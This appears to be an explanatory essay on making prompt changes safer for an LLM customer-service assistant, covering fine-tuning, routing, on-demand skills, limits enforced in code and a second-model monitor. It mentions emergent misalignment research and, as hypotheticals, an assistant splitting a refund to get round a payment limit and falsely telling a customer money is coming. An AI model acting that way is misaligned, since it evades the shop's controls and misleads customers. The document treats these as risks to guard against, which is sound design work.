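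Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour outside that task. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which it wrote insecure code without telling the user. The resulting model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. The effect didn't appear when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The researchers trained the model on bad behaviour, so their result doesn't show how often a sensible correction does harm.

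Providers also retrain models to remove unwanted habits, but the correction doesn't always last. Breunig tracked changes to the rules in Claude's system prompts from Opus 4.6 to Opus 5. Breunig thinks rules disappear once training has fixed a habit, and that rules against words like "honestly" and "actually" came back because the habit did. This explanation is plausible but hasn't been measured, because the prompts don't show what happened in training.

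For the shop, fine-tuning also makes mistakes harder to undo. The developer can delete a bad sentence from a prompt and measure the effect, but to isolate the effect of one training example, they may have to train the model again without it. The shop would also have to repeat the fine-tuning when it moved to a new model. That may be worth the effort for a correction that rarely changes and applies to thousands of similar messages, but probably not for a rule based on one smashed lamp.

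### Giving each kind of message its own prompt

A developer can limit which answers an edit affects by sending different kinds of message to different prompts, a method called *routing*. If the shop has separate prompts for refunds and opening hours, a new rule in the refund prompt can't change an answer about opening hours. The sofa regression could still happen, since messages about the lamp and the sofa would both go to the refund prompt.

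The router can make mistakes of its own. Suppose one general prompt answers 85% of messages correctly. Separate prompts answer 92% correctly when the router chooses the right one, but only 40% when it chooses the wrong one. If the router is right in a share a of cases, overall accuracy is

0.92a + 0.40(1 − a).

This exceeds 85% only if a is above about 87%. With a router that is right 95% of the time, the assistant would answer 89% of messages correctly. Some messages also belong to two groups, such as a complaint about a broken lamp that also asks when the shop opens. Rules that apply everywhere, such as those on privacy, have to appear in every prompt, and a developer may update one copy and forget another.

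Upsun used four AI reviewers, each looking for a different kind of defect in the same code. The company therefore paid four times for models to read the same files, and it received duplicate findings. Replacing them with one reviewer and shortening the prompt more than halved the cost per review and made reviews about 25% faster. Upsun still thinks a dedicated security reviewer might do better for a security product, though its own tests haven't shown this. The result is evidence against using specialists whose work overlaps, but it doesn't test routing because all four reviewers received the same input.

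### Loading instructions only when they are needed

Another option is to keep one short prompt and let the model fetch further instructions when it needs them. Claude Code does this with skills for code review and verification, so changing the code review skill can't affect a session that never opens it. It also withholds the full descriptions of some tools until the model searches for them.

The model must recognise when it needs the extra text. Suppose the shop moves its rules on damaged items into a skill. If the assistant opens the skill for 90% of the messages that need it and then follows the rules 95% of the time, it follows them for about 86% of those messages. Keeping the rules in the main prompt would be better if the assistant followed them more than 86% of the time there, despite the other text. A rate of 86% may be acceptable for a harmless preference, but it isn't for the $100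 limit.

Anthropic suggests giving Fable 5 a tool for showing a user an exact message during a long job, but warns that the model rarely uses it unless the system prompt includes instructions on when to use it. So the system prompt may need a short instruction for each optional resource.

A skill can also contradict the rest of the prompt. Anthropic read records of its staff using Claude Code and found requests that combined advice to leave documentation "as appropriate" with an order not to add comments. Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but resolving the conflict took effort. For GPT-6, OpenAI recommends stating that the user's instructions take precedence over a skill's. It also suggests asking the model to name the skill file and quote the instruction whenever a skill makes it stop or change direction. The developer can then check that instruction first, although the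 model's explanation could be wrong.

Anthropic's coding evaluations tested the shorter prompt as a whole, and the company doesn't report what the move to skills contributed. A developer who makes the same move needs tests where the model should open a skill, tests where it shouldn't, and a record of which skills it opened in each.

### Putting hard rules in code

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends reserving words like "always" and "never" for requirements that have no exceptions, such as safety rules and required fields in an output. Software can enforce many of these requirements even when the model doesn't follow its prompt. For example, the shop's software could block any refund over $100 that a colleague hasn't approved. The assistant might still try to refund the $900 sofa after an edit to its prompt, but the payment wouldn't go through.

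Claude Code uses this approach for delegation. The prompt can include an instruction to use few subagents, while separate settings limit how many can run at once and how many levels deep they can delegate. Anthropic calls these limits deterministic, meaning they apply however the prompt is worded.

Code can enforce only what it can check. A payment system can check the amount of a refund, but not whether a lamp really arrived broken. The rule in the code also has to match the purpose of the policy. If it limits each payment separately, the assistant could refund the sofa in nine payments of $100, so the limit has to apply to the whole order. And if the code blocks a refund but the assistant doesn't read the error message, it may tell the customer that the money is on its way.

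A hard limit can also cause regressions. In Han and Kim's experiment, the 200-token limit no longer suited the tuned prompts. So the shop also has to rerun its tests after changing the code, and the sofa test should check both that no money was paid and that the customer received a truthful answer.

A second model can check rules that require too much judgement for ordinary code. Claude Code's auto mode uses one to examine each proposed action along with the user's instructions. Shihipar told Willison that if a user says not to upload code and Claude tries anyway, the second model can block the upload. Editing the main prompt doesn't change the second model's instructions, so the two are less likely to fail together. The second model can still make mistakes, and Wu said auto mode doesn't catch everything. For the shop, such a model could check whether a customer's photo shows damage, while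 ordinary code continued to enforce the $100 limit.
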